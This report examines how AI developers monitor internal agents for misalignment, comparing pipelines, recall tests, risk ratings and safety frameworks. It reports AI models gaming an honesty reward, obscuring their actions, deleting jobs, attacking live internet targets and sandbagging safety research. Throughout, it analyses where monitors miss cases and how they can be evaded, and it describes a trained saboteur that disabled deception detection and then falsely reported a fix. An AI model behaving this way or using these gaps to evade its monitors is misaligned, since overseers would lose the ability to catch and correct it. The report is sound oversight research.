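While training Mythos Preview in February 2026, Anthropic noticed the model addressing notes to "the reviewer" in code comments and replies, even on tasks whose instructions mentioned no reviewer. The model had apparently picked up this habit from training tasks that did mention one. It had also learned to add excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the tasks. The episode shows how a model can adapt its writing to an audience it expects to judge the work. It is not evidence about the offline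 pipeline for employees' agents, because separate monitors cover training.

The offline pipeline then had its most useful test on live traffic with Mythos Preview. Anthropic had observed the model taking misaligned actions to finish difficult tasks and, in rare cases with earlier versions, actively obscuring what it had done. The pipeline alerted researchers to several of the most important dangerous actions of the internal deployment. Often someone had also noticed these actions by another route, so they provide the same kind of check on the pipeline as employee reports do at OpenAI, with the same bias towards conspicuous cases.

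The pipeline also found several instances of dishonesty that nobody had otherwise detected, which is better evidence of its value.

Mythos Preview twice inadvertently deleted large numbers of jobs (programs queued or running on a computing cluster). The monitor flagged the individual exchanges, but the pipeline did not pass the incidents on to a researcher. Anthropic thought this was probably because the second stage emphasizes high-risk pathways, and said it would still like the pipeline to report such clear violations of what the user wanted.

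These two cases show a drawback of focusing monitoring on catastrophe. Employees care about accidental deletion of other people's work, but a filter tuned for sabotage will rank it low. A later mass deletion was discovered only through the damage it caused, because no monitor covered the agents responsible.

After an alert, staff discuss the behaviour on the company's internal messaging system and decide how much effort to put into it. Anthropic is more likely to form a dedicated team for a major recurring problem than for a rare one with no clear path to serious harm. It had not tested how well such investigations catch subtle misalignment. It considered whether a model could interfere with an investigation, and was somewhat reassured because investigators talk partly in person and would probably notice serious tampering with their messages.

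### How monitoring supports the risk rating

A model causes harm by these pathways only if it attempts something harmful and succeeds. In April 2026, Anthropic assessed these two conditions separately for Mythos Preview. It judged that the model was unlikely to attempt harm, based on alignment tests and experience from the model's use. It also judged, based on its monitoring and security, that an attempt would probably fail or be discovered in time to limit the damage.

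Two months earlier, Anthropic's case for Opus 4.6 had relied less on monitoring. The main argument was that the model had no consistent dangerous goals and could not have hidden such goals from the company's tests. Anthropic then argued that the model's limited ability to reason covertly or carry out complicated long-term plans would make ambitious sabotage very difficult under monitoring. As models improve at both, such a case depends more on the monitoring.

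One experiment suggests why Anthropic wants both alignment audits and live monitoring. Researchers trained a model to insert bugs into code, but only after it had worked across several sessions that shared a memory file. The company's alignment audit, which tests a model for hidden goals and bad behaviour, found nothing wrong, but the monitoring detected the harmful behaviour. An audit has to recreate the situation in which a model misbehaves, while a live monitor only has to recognise the misbehaviour when it occurs.

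#### Would a model attack more than once?

In April, Anthropic based its case for after-the-fact monitoring partly on a guess that if Mythos Preview ever attempted serious sabotage, it would probably do so several times, giving the monitors several chances to catch it. Anthropic argued that separate copies of the model would decide roughly independently whether to attack at each good opportunity, so even a model that tried to attack exactly once would more likely than not attack either never or at least twice.

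The arithmetic behind this is correct. With many opportunities and an average of λ attacks, the chance of exactly one attack is about λ*e*^(−λ), which peaks at 37% when λ = 1. The chance of either no attack or at least two is therefore never below 63%.

But a monitor has nothing to catch in cases with no attack. At λ = 1, the chance of no attack and the chance of exactly one are both 37%. The model attacks at least once in the remaining 63% of cases, and in 58% of those it attacks only once. Repeated attacks are more likely than a single attack only when λ is above about 1.26. If the model attacks very rarely, almost every case with an attack will have just one.

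Anthropic's argument therefore doesn't establish that a model which attacks once will probably attack again. It holds up well for a model with a fairly strong tendency to attack, which is reassuring because such a model would probably do the most damage. For rare, isolated attempts, the company depends on the monitor's recall on a single attempt. Anthropic made an exception to its argument for an attack that changes the model's weights or instructions in a way that discourages later attacks.

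#### Known gaps in coverage

Anthropic disclosed that its monitoring system missed some agent use and that there were simple ways to disable it. It also said that a sufficiently aware model could in principle predict some of the gaps in coverage. It left the details out of the public version to keep them out of search indexes and future models' training data. When researchers asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the system's main weaknesses, the models did not name the ones that worried Anthropic most. A METR employee who spent three weeks attacking the system found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those Anthropic already knew about.

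Anthropic concluded from this that the gaps in coverage probably acted like a fixed reduction in recall. Suppose a system covers 80% of activity and its monitor catches 90% of the harmful actions it reads (both figures are invented). The system catches 72% of harmful actions if they are spread evenly across all activity, but none if the model can confine them to the uncovered 20%. Anthropic was assuming that Mythos Preview was much closer to the first case than to the second.

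That was a reasonable assumption in April given the model's answers, though those answers are weak evidence if the model had a motive to conceal what it knew. Anthropic acknowledged that the protection relied heavily on secrecy. It would be less effective if a knowledgeable person or an earlier Claude model had deliberately poisoned the model's training data with instructions. Anthropic's argument for its monitoring is therefore strongest for misalignment that arises by accident.

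#### The August argument

By August Anthropic had turned the argument into a more formal one. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, an explanation written for outside readers, describes misalignment as the most formalised of the report's threat models. As thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, sets it out, the risk is the total catastrophic harm to be expected from misaligned behaviour after safeguards have done their work. Anthropic splits it into three sources:

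1. forms of misalignment that it already knows about;
2. unknown and severe misalignment that is pervasive, meaning that it would appear across a wide range of situations;
3. unknown and severe misalignment that appears only in particular contexts.

For each source, the risk is *p* × *h* × *u*, where *p* is the probability that the misalignment occurs, *h* is the expected harm if it does, and *u* is the fraction of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent. Monitoring most directly lowers *u*, because it can expose an attempt before the damage spreads. It also affects the estimate of *p*, because Anthropic expects it would have noticed pervasive misalignment while its staff were using the model.

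Using the same evidence for both estimates is risky because a blind spot in the monitors would lead Anthropic to underestimate the chance that the misalignment exists and overestimate its ability to limit the harm. thezvi made a similar objection to the claim that safeguards were somewhat likely to mitigate harm from unknown pervasive misalignment, arguing that if the company hasn't detected the misalignment, it probably hasn't mitigated it either.

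An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the monitors have a serious blind spot. Without the blind spot, *p* is 0.1% and *u* is 5%, and with it, *p* is 5% and *u* is 90%. Multiplying the average *p* by the average *u* gives about 0.08%, but averaging the two products gives about 0.45%, nearly six times as much, because most of the risk comes from the case where the monitors have the blind spot.

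Anthropic acknowledged this dependence, noting that many of its claims would fail if its models had strong covert capabilities, meaning that they could reason and act without leaving visible signs. Its evidence against this came from tests of whether models could reason without writing their thoughts down, keep things out of their chain of thought and choose when to act. But, as thezvi pointed out, a model with such capabilities might also recognise the tests, so the results are not fully independent evidence that the models lack them.

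thezvi was also sceptical of the argument that a model would have to think about sabotage often enough for the monitors to catch it at least once. This assumes that dangerous reasoning would look different from the milder misalignment that Anthropic already sees and tolerates. The same doubt applies to deliberate underperformance. A monitor may catch a model that consciously decides to do poor work, but not one that simply makes less effort on tasks it dislikes. The later finding that GPT-6 Astra held back on safety research, often without any obvious decision in its chain of thought, makes this objection stronger.

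### From "very low" to "low"

In October 2025 and February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage as very low but not negligible. In April 2026 it kept the rating at very low but said the risk was higher than for previous models, because Mythos Preview was more capable and worked with more autonomy. Anthropic raised the rating to low in a report it published on 14 August. The report covered the period to 15 July, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

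By thezvi's account, Anthropic chose the higher rating out of caution because its uncertainty had increased, although its claims still pointed to a very low risk. Its formal argument had not produced a higher number. Axios reported that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents.

rud.is identifies the main cause as an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. The institute had removed the usual cybersecurity safeguards and deliberately allowed internet access. In ten of 122 runs of one challenge, models took action against real targets on the live internet, and Claude Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19 separate actions. The runs took place in late July, after the period that the report covered, and Anthropic had not yet seen the transcripts when it published its rating.

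These results are weak evidence of how often Claude misbehaves in ordinary coding work at Anthropic, because the models were attempting a hacking challenge without their normal safeguards, which is very different from editing a colleague's code. But they are relevant to the estimate of *p*, because they show that a Claude model will sometimes take seriously harmful actions against real people in pursuit of a narrow goal.

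The earlier break-ins, during evaluations run by a third party, are relevant to *u*. Anthropic found them only after OpenAI disclosed its own incident, which prompted a search of past transcripts. thezvi took this as a reason to doubt the assurance that Anthropic would notice if its models behaved very badly. That criticism is fair for the company's monitoring as a whole, but weaker for the monitors on internal coding agents, which were not set up to read those evaluations. It was sensible to raise the rating before the investigation had finished, because the incidents had weakened both parts of the argument.

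The ratings are only loosely comparable over time. The February assessment included innocent mistakes that a model might make in high-stakes situations, while the April and August assessments excluded honest mistakes. The rating rose even though the definition had narrowed on this point, so Anthropic's concern may have grown more than the change of label suggests. The labels also don't correspond to published probabilities. Anthropic said in the pilot report that it did not understand the pathways well enough for its staff to agree on a precise estimate.

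## Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI: commitments and disclosed practice

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published results from monitors that read their own agents' work. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have mostly published safety frameworks, which are policies on the risks a developer tracks and the safeguards it will apply. A developer may not yet have built the monitoring it promises in its framework, or may run monitors that the framework doesn't mention. Google DeepMind has gone furthest of the three. Its framework covers internal agents, it has built a prototype monitor, and by July 2026 it was running monitors on agents inside the company.

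### Misalignment in Google DeepMind's framework

Google DeepMind published its first Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, which focused mainly on misuse by people. In February 2025 it announced a second version that also addressed deceptive alignment, the risk that an autonomous system deliberately undermines human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). In *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, an update from the company's AGI safety team, Shah and Farquhar (2026) claim that this made Google DeepMind the first company with a section on misalignment in such a framework.

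Version 2 set two capability levels for instrumental reasoning, meaning a model's ability to work out what would help it reach a goal, such as hiding what it is doing. A model reaches the lower level when it could undermine human control if nobody added safeguards. Google DeepMind's initial safeguard for that level was automated monitoring, and a model reaches the higher level when such monitoring is no longer adequate.

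These levels had little force at first. In September 2025 Google DeepMind (2025) announced that it had expanded the framework to cover misaligned models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. But version 3 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* still described its misalignment levels as exploratory and "intended for illustration only", and it included no explicit criteria for deciding whether the risk at those levels was acceptable.

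Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), published in April, has a firmer procedure:

1. The company tests a model's situational awareness (its ability to discover and use details of its setting) and its stealth (its ability to get around basic oversight). The model reaches a tracked level if, without further safeguards, the company "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control".
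2. The company then periodically assesses the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from high-risk internal deployments. It may consider the model's tendencies and abilities as well as its own defences.
3. If the risk from internal use is unacceptable without more safeguards, the company applies them. Its example is chain-of-thought monitoring on high-risk deployments.

Monitoring was the default response to the lower level in version 2, but in version 3.1 it is an example of what Google DeepMind will do if an assessment turns out badly. The company can also accept the risk if it judges the model very unlikely to have harmful tendencies. This is somewhat circular, since reading an internal agent's sessions is one of the best ways to learn its tendencies. A company that started monitoring only after a worrying assessment would have less evidence for that assessment.

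Google DeepMind's commitments are also loose about timing. The company promises a full capability assessment before a new model's first *external* deployment. High-risk internal deployments of a model at the tracked level also need approval, but staff could be using a model before the assessment that determines whether it has reached that level. The company says it manages risk throughout development and may test more often, which partly closes this gap. The requirement to reduce misalignment risk to an acceptable level does not apply to further development of the model.

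Version 3.1 has no equivalent of the old higher level, where monitoring stops being adequate, and its two upper levels concern AI research instead. A model reaches one when its use has substantially accelerated AI progress, and the other when it could fully automate, at roughly comparable cost, the work of any Google team improving AI capabilities. At either level, Google DeepMind must support its risk assessment with a safety case before external or high-risk internal deployment.

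Research ability is an imperfect stand-in for the ability to evade a monitor. A model might learn to evade one without speeding up research much, and the company would have to catch this in its periodic assessments, which can consider whether a model might circumvent or disable the safeguards. Relying on these assessments is more flexible than using a fixed level but leaves more to the company's judgement. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, welcomed the new tracked levels but called the governance section thin and objected to its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

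As for what replaces chain-of-thought monitoring if it stops working, Shah and Farquhar expect Google DeepMind to rely next on AI control.

### From a prototype to running monitors

Google DeepMind set out its plans for monitoring its own agents for misalignment in an AI Control Roadmap on 18 June 2026. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) reported that the company treats powerful agents as potential insider threats. For planning purposes, it assumes that an agent could be misaligned and might try to evade oversight, exfiltrate a model or create an unauthorised deployment.

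Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026) reports that the plan proposes about 15 safeguards. One aim is a monitor that compares an agent's behaviour with what is normal for its task, detects deviations as they happen and quickly cuts off the agent's access. Such a monitor could still be useful if the agent's written reasoning became unreadable. But internal engineering work varies enormously, so legitimate work that nobody has tried before would also look abnormal.

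Google DeepMind had already built a simpler internal prototype, which reviews coding agents' trajectories after the fact and escalates suspicious findings to people. By June it had analysed roughly one million coding-agent tasks, which eWeek's *Google DeepMind Roadmap Sets Security Controls for AI Agents* describes as internal. If a task is comparable to one of OpenAI's trajectories, this is at most a twentieth of what OpenAI's monitor had processed by March.

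According to Google DeepMind, most flagged events did not stem from adversarial intent. More often, the agent had misinterpreted its instructions or been overeager to achieve the user's goal. OpenAI described much the same pattern in March. The two companies use different models and monitors, so their agreement is some reason to think the pattern is real.

The finding is weaker evidence about malicious behaviour, because "the majority" could mean anything from almost no malicious events to nearly half of the flags. Even if Google DeepMind meant almost none, the monitor could have missed a few well-hidden cases. A breakdown of flags also doesn't measure frequency, which requires dividing the number of flags by the number of tasks.

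Google DeepMind says the prototype also helped it build a live monitor for its Gemini Spark agent, which lets the company respond in real time to problems such as unintentional data deletion. eWeek combines this with the review of a million tasks, but Fortune gives the deletion example when describing the Gemini Spark monitor.

The clearest statement that monitoring had gone beyond a prototype came in July, when Shah and Farquhar wrote that their team had worked with Google's security teams to build monitoring systems and integrate them into internally deployed agents. They said the team was improving the monitors' quality, coverage and efficiency, but gave no figures for any of these. The work on coverage suggests that some internal activity was still unmonitored.

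Google DeepMind has also run what it calls honeypot evaluations, which test whether its models would take an opportunity to misbehave. Researchers take real situations from deployment and look for sabotage that only a misaligned model would attempt. eWeek reports that a test published in May 2026 found no unprompted scheming by Gemini in a real internal setting. Scheming or sabotage appeared in some tests, but only when the prompt encouraged agency, situational awareness or hidden goals. Shah and Farquhar guess that these evaluations might catch early schemers but are unlikely to catch very competent ones.

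The same team investigates why a model did something suspicious. In one case, it traced apparent self-preservation to ambiguous instructions. Such follow-up is a useful addition to monitoring, because an alert alone would not have ruled out real self-preservation.

Two other pieces of Google DeepMind's work are relevant to monitoring but are not results from it. The framework report for Gemini 3 Pro uses tests of the model's instrumental reasoning and an analysis of how legible its chain of thought is, which help predict whether a monitor could follow the model's thinking. The company also uses activation probes in production, but Shah and Farquhar describe these as protection against misuse.

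### Meta's promises about internal use

Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* is unusually explicit about the possibility that a model might defeat its monitor. The framework, whose second version dates from April 2026, added loss of control to the catastrophic risks Meta tracks. Meta considers this risk about as likely in internal deployment as in any other kind. One of the two outcomes Meta wants to prevent is losing its ability to monitor AI behaviour during operation, either because a model disables or corrupts the monitor or changes its behaviour to look compliant.

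Meta tests in stages whether a model could evade monitoring. Researchers first give the model a main task and a competing side task. If it can do both without doing the main task much worse, it might hide a harmful task behind useful work, so it moves on to a harder test, in which it has to identify a monitoring system and bypass it undetected. If the results suggest that the model could substantially contribute to a loss of control, Meta does further threat modelling and prepares safety cases to decide how serious the risk is.

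A model meets the harder test if it can evade detection "with high consistency", or if Meta can't reasonably rule that out. This threshold may be too high. A model with a 20% chance of evading its monitor on each attempt would have about an 89% chance (1 − 0.8^10) of evading it at least once in ten independent attempts. The monitor would almost certainly catch at least one of the ten, but perhaps only after a successful attempt had done irreversible harm.

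Meta also measures how its models tend to behave, but its example thresholds are lenient enough to leave a lot of misbehavior for monitoring to catch. It would accept a score of at least 40% on MASK, which tests whether a model stays honest under pressure to lie, and a score of at most 50% on a test of agent misalignment.

Meta requires no specific loss-of-control safeguards for a model that fails its capability checkpoints. But the misbehaviour that OpenAI and Google DeepMind found was mostly overeagerness, and an overeager agent can delete data or bypass a restriction without being good at deception. Google DeepMind's tracked level has the same limitation because it also depends on stealth. Rules designed for models that are good at scheming make sense for catastrophic risks, but they would not by themselves require developers to monitor the agents that cause most of the trouble now.

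Meta's main commitment on internal use is to assess the catastrophic risk from it regularly. Where appropriate, it will give the relevant authorities a summary in an internal-use risk report that relies particularly on monitoring and on evaluations tied to internal deployment. This commitment implies some monitoring but does not describe any, and Meta promises the summary only to authorities, not to the public. Elsewhere in the framework, Meta expects to need new systems to assess threats to human oversight and containment, including monitors that analyse how its staff use internally deployed models.

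LlamaFirewall is the closest thing to a running system in the framework. Meta deploys it to detect prompt injection and similar risks, partly by auditing a model's chain of thought. This auditing resembles misalignment monitoring, but Meta presents the tool as a defence against outsiders who try to hijack a model. The framework contains no alert counts, coverage or detection rates for Meta's own agents.

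Meta's reports on individual models could provide more evidence. Meta announced a Safety & Preparedness Report for its model Muse Spark together with the new framework. Its policy is for such reports to include evidence of risks seen during internal deployment.

### xAI's general language

xAI commits to less that bears on internal agents. In its framework of June 2026, xAI (2026) defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, but calls exact scenarios "speculative and difficult to precisely specify". Its listed measures are training against behaviour such as deception, testing agents in sandboxes, simulated deployments and monitoring after deployment. It makes no specific promise to read the records of its own coding or research agents.

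Parts of xAI's framework could still apply to its own coding and research agents, though none of them would reveal an agent secretly falsifying an experiment. xAI may re-evaluate a model if the model's use or integration into xAI's systems materially increases risk. It lists real-time monitoring, automated alerts and employee reports among the ways it may learn of a serious incident. Its security measures include real-time monitoring to prevent unauthorised transfer of model weights, which might stop an agent as well as a person.

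xAI's December 2025 framework (xAI, 2025) included two specifics that the June version omits. xAI said it might publish the share of its code or code changes that its models generated, which would have given outsiders a rough idea of how much internal work needed monitoring. The framework also required a dishonesty rate below 50% on MASK, a limit about as lenient as Meta's.

xAI's earlier framework also relied on public scrutiny of Grok, its chatbot, on the social network X. Public users can notice when Grok misleads them, but they never see what an agent does inside the company. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a critique of an earlier version, objects that xAI did not clarify whether "deployment" included internal use. It also argues that tests of a model's behaviour before deployment cannot provide strong evidence against misalignment, so a developer needs ways to catch a model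 that misbehaves later. Experience at OpenAI and Anthropic supports this second objection, since both found behaviour in real use that nobody had requested.

There appears to be no public account of a misalignment monitor on xAI's internal agents. This doesn't show that xAI has none, since a framework need not list every internal tool, and a company may keep its monitors private for security reasons or to avoid criticism. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI lists the framework, model cards and safety evaluations as the documents it publishes.

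### Are other laboratories behind OpenAI?

When Williams announced OpenAI's results in March 2026, he wrote that, as far as he knew, other laboratories' monitoring was worse in resources, coverage and capability. He gave this as a reason to publish, because he wanted monitoring to become an industry norm. This is a competitor's opinion, and he could not see most of what his rivals were doing.

| Developer | Monitor on internal agents | Scale disclosed | Findings disclosed |
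|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Running | Tens of millions of trajectories in five months | About 1,000 moderate alerts, none at the top level |
| Anthropic | Running | Most internal agent use by April 2026 | Rates for four kinds of misconduct, and recall on synthetic attacks |
| Google DeepMind | Running by July 2026 | About one million tasks, read by a prototype | Mostly misinterpretation or overeagerness |
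| Meta | None described in its framework | No figures in its framework | No figures in its framework |
| xAI | None described in its framework | No figures in its framework | No figures in its framework |

The public record of March 2026 is consistent with what Williams said about coverage. OpenAI reported near-complete coverage of its internal coding agents, while Anthropic's published account still centred on one coding tool and Google DeepMind had not yet described its prototype. OpenAI's lead looked smaller within months, after Anthropic extended its monitors, and reviewers reported the gap in OpenAI's monitoring of Codex traffic.

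The claim about capability is much harder to support. Ranking the monitors would require testing them on the same harmful trajectories, and the companies' published figures come from different tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises an assessment in which Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part. It describes their monitoring systems as varying in quality but does not rank them. METR drew partly on nonpublic information about the companies' monitoring, so their publications do not describe all of it. xAI is not among the companies the report lists.

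General safety rankings help only a little in comparing how developers monitor their own agents. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Anthropic had the highest overall grade, Meta rose from sixth to fourth place, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh with a failing grade. The index covers six areas of safety practice, including governance and risk assessment, and a company could do well in most of them while barely monitoring its own agents. Williams was probably right about coverage at the time he wrote, as far as outsiders could tell, but the public evidence isn't enough to show whether OpenAI's monitor was also better at catching misbehaviour.

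## Controlled tests of how well the monitors detect misbehaviour

Researchers can't measure a monitor's recall from live traffic because they don't know how many bad trajectories went unflagged. They therefore stage misbehaviour, or collect known cases, and count how many the monitor catches.

The false positive rate is easier to measure because nearly all real traffic is harmless, so the share that a monitor flags is close to that rate. Published results therefore often report recall on staged cases alongside the flag rate on ordinary work. These two figures are more informative when the staged cases closely resemble the misbehaviour a company should expect.

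### Anthropic's tests of the first reading

Anthropic published detailed figures for its two offline monitors in April 2026, when both were monitoring internal use of Mythos Preview. Many of the test cases came from *SHADE-Arena*, a set of tasks Anthropic had built a year earlier. In these tasks, an agent receives a harmless main task and a harmful side task, and a monitor later reads the transcript and rates how suspicious it looks. Other cases were synthetic, and a handful came from real internal use.

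The completion-only monitor, which reads the agent's output but not the user's request, flagged 96% of SHADE-Arena conversations that researchers had picked for their stealth. It flagged only 72% of single pieces of synthetic reasoning, which Anthropic had produced by prompting a model that lacked the usual refusals to play a misaligned agent doing coding, infrastructure or alignment work. In some of the misses, the agent considered a harmful action and then rejected it. These cases cause no damage, but a developer would still want to know that its model had considered sabotage.

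The two figures may differ partly because one is measured per completion and the other per conversation. A conversation contains many completions, and the monitor needs to catch only one of them. If the monitor had a 72% chance of catching each incriminating completion and its misses were independent, it would have about a 98% chance of catching at least one of three (1 − 0.28³).

Anthropic ran a wider range of tests on both versions of the fuller monitor, the earlier one that answered immediately and the later one that reasoned first.

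| Test set | Earlier version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic transcripts of dangerous or scheming behaviour | 92% | 100% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent reasons before acting | 94% | 97% |
| SHADE-Arena, agent does not | 89% | 94% |
| Minimal-LinuxBench, 69 cases where Mythos Preview achieved a harmful side objective | 70% | 93% |
| MonitorBench Hard, 20 cases | 90% | 87% |
| The same cases inside much longer transcripts | 68% | 63% |
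| Transcripts from an internal red-teaming exercise | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Real internal transcripts showing recklessness or a security risk | 6 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| Live internal traffic flagged | 0.3% | 1% |

The later version looks better on most rows, but it also flagged about three times as much live traffic. Almost any monitor catches more misbehaviour when it flags more, so some of the rise from 70% to 93% may come from the extra flags. A fairer comparison would set both versions to flag the same share of ordinary work and then compare their recall.

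The row for real internal transcripts matters despite its small size, because these agents were doing actual work. The later monitor caught every synthetic case but missed two of the seven real ones. Seven cases are too few for a precise estimate (a 95% confidence interval for the true recall runs from about 29% to 96%), and recklessness is often less blatant than scheming. Still, the two misses are a reason not to treat the 100% recall on synthetic cases as an estimate of performance in use.

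Monitors also miss more misbehaviour when transcripts are long. In a harder version of the MonitorBench test, the later monitor's recall fell to 32%, although Anthropic considered this version less like its real system, which runs the monitor many times per session. The low recall seems a good reason to keep running it that often, since internal agents work on increasingly long tasks.

Anthropic concluded that the fuller monitor's recall was probably high, but that certain attack strategies could make recall very low if a model knew about them. The best strategy a METR employee devised got past the monitor almost every time. The averages in the table therefore apply only to agents that are not using a strategy tailored to this monitor.

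Results from outside Anthropic are somewhat lower. For *MALT* (2025), METR assembled 10,919 transcripts of 21 models working on software and research problems. Some contained naturally occurring misbehaviour, and others contained misbehaviour that researchers had prompted. METR then used simple monitors, each a prompted language model, to identify reward hacking and sandbagging. The best scored 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging on AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen bad run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one.

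Despite those high scores, the best monitors caught 80% to 90% of the bad runs at a false positive rate of 5%, which is too high for any company to operate at. On 10 million harmless trajectories, it would produce 500,000 false alerts. The share of OpenAI's trajectories that led to a moderate alert was at least a thousand times smaller than 5%. Raising the alert threshold reduces false alerts but also lowers recall, so these monitors would catch fewer bad runs at a workable false positive rate, though the published figures don't show how many fewer.

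### What the second stage throws away

A flag is useful only if it leads to action. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, objects that Anthropic reports how often its monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how often those attacks pass through the later filters and reach a human reviewer.

The April assessment contains a small exception, in which Anthropic inserted the five transcripts from its red-teaming exercise into a day of ordinary traffic. The second stage, which discards about 95% of the fuller monitor's flags, kept four of the five. This is the right kind of test, but it had far too few cases, because four out of five is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 28% to over 99%. Anthropic did not test the other monitor's second stage this way, and it ran no end-to-end test with transcripts generated to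 defeat the system.

According to thezvi's account of the August 2026 report, the first stage did very well on most tests, and the second stage then cut false positives by a factor of about 185. In two cases, however, the second stage also discarded most of the true positives. This filter may have been about nine times as strict as the April one, which let through one flag in 20, but the figures may not be comparable because the August factor could include the summarising step that follows the filter.

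Losing most of the real cases sounds like a failure, but whether it is depends on what the reviewers could otherwise have read. Suppose that in one week the first stage flags 2 harmful trajectories and 9,250 harmless ones, and that people have time to read about 50. (The numbers are invented, apart from the factor of 185.)

| Second stage | Harmless cases left | Harmful cases left | Harmful cases people can expect to find if they read 50 |
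|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,250 | 2 | 0.01 |
| Cuts false positives 20-fold, keeps 80% of real cases | about 460 | 1.6 | 0.17 |
| Cuts false positives 185-fold, keeps 40% of real cases | 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

With a fixed number of reviewers, the strict filter is clearly best, even though it discards more than half of the real cases. The looser filter would find twice as many real cases but would need nine times as many reviewers. Anthropic's reviewers read about 50 trajectories a week in both April and August, so at least some of the lost recall results from a choice about staffing. Adding a few more people who can read transcripts seems a cheap way for a company of Anthropic's size to recover some of that recall.

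thezvi makes a more worrying point. If the filter drops real cases more or less at random, enough will still get through to expose a recurring problem, but if the losses follow a predictable pattern, a whole type of misbehaviour could go unseen. The August argument for low risk depends on which of these is true, because one link in it, as *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains, is that the monitoring will detect at least one of several attempts.

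Suppose the first stage catches 95% of attempts and the second keeps 40% of those. Each attempt then has a 38% chance of reaching a person, and with five independent attempts there is about a 91% chance that at least one does. But if the second stage drops all five for the same reason, none reaches a person. Average recall can be the same in both cases, so a developer also needs to report recall separately for each type of misbehaviour.

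Sampling also reduces the share of misbehaviour that the monitors catch. According to rud.is, the fuller monitor read 25% of potentially impactful tool calls from the common coding agents in August. An action outside the sample can still be detected when the monitor reads a later step of the same session, and the completion-only monitor forwards anything suspicious. Sampling therefore misses less than three quarters of what the monitor would otherwise catch, but recall measured in a test where the monitor reads every transcript doesn't include this loss.

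GovAI recommends that companies publish the share of model output they monitor for each type of deployment, and the share of synthetic attacks that the whole pipeline sends to a human. Measuring the second figure need not take much work. About 60 planted transcripts would be enough to estimate a true rate of 80% to within roughly ten percentage points. At that rate, reviewers would have to read about 48 of them, which is about as many transcripts as Anthropic currently reviews in a week. The company could spread them over several months so that nobody knew when to expect one.

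### OpenAI's perfect score

OpenAI's March 2026 monitor got a perfect score on a test of code sabotage that the company considered easier than live monitoring. The test can't show how far the monitor's ability exceeds what the test requires, or whether OpenAI's next monitor is better, because a weaker and a stronger monitor may both get everything right. Sabotaged code is also relatively easy to detect, since a reader can often compare what the code does with what the user asked for. There is much less to compare when a research agent puts too little effort into an experiment. Anthropic's figures give a rough idea of how far performance can drop between an easy test and a realistic one, since the same monitor scored 100% on synthetic transcripts and five out of seven on real ones.

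OpenAI acknowledged that it could not yet measure how much misbehaviour its monitor misses on real traffic, which is more useful to know than the score. The same limitation applies to every developer, including Anthropic, which inferred its estimate of high recall from test sets.

### An audit with three planted saboteurs

Anthropic has also tested whether it would detect a sabotaging model before deploying it. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of an internal model to sabotage work at Anthropic and compared them with two benign versions. All five were based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 with added knowledge of the company.

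To make the saboteurs, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage real tasks from internal use, removed the instruction and the private reasoning from the record, and trained on the rest. One saboteur was trained on examples of egregious sabotage, such as deleting files while claiming to tidy up code. The other two were trained on examples meant to be subtle, although some turned out blatant. One of these two was also trained on invented documents about a Claude that turns against Anthropic after seeing it behave unethically. The saboteurs mostly behaved normally on work unrelated to the company, so an auditor who tested them only on general tasks would have had trouble telling them apart.

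An automated auditing agent then tested the models much as Anthropic does before a release, producing about 2,100 transcripts from around 700 starting instructions. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to judge the results without knowing which model was which. He classified all five models correctly, giving each saboteur a more than 97% chance of trying to sabotage the company and each benign model less than 50%.

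Bowman found direct evidence of sabotage in the transcripts. In one, a saboteur received an urgent request to repair a crashing service that monitored model outputs. It switched off the detection of deception and self-preservation, then reported that the service was fixed. In another, the model's reasoning mentioned its "actual hidden goal" of sabotaging Anthropic. Without this evidence, the result could more easily be put down to luck, since an auditor who knew that three of the five models were saboteurs would guess all five correctly one time in ten.

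Working alone, the automated auditor identified only the egregious saboteur. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always described the other two correctly, but those findings were lost when it combined thousands of transcripts into one report and a set of average scores. All five models, including the benign ones, behaved oddly more often than Anthropic's released models, so the sabotage did not stand out. Treutlein and colleagues note that the averages would have exposed all three saboteurs if the benign models had been as well behaved as a released one.

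In much the same way, Anthropic's live pipeline flagged Mythos Preview's accidental job deletions on the first reading but dropped them at a later stage. So better first readers may not help much unless the later stages improve too.

The audit is good evidence that Anthropic would catch a model that does not try to hide. The saboteurs had not been trained to conceal their aims during an audit or to recognise one. They also sometimes sabotaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. The models that matter most are those that underperform subtly, hide their goals or notice when they are being tested, and Treutlein and colleagues suggest repeating the exercise with such models.

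Auditing is also easier than monitoring in one important respect. An auditor has to reach a verdict on a model, so a few damning transcripts out of 2,100 are enough, even if the auditor overlooks others, as Bowman did. A monitor has to catch the particular session in which the damage happens. The base rates also differ. Three of the five audited models were guilty, so giving a benign one a substantial probability of guilt led at worst to some extra investigation. A monitor that gave harmless sessions the same probability would flag far more of them than its reviewers could check.

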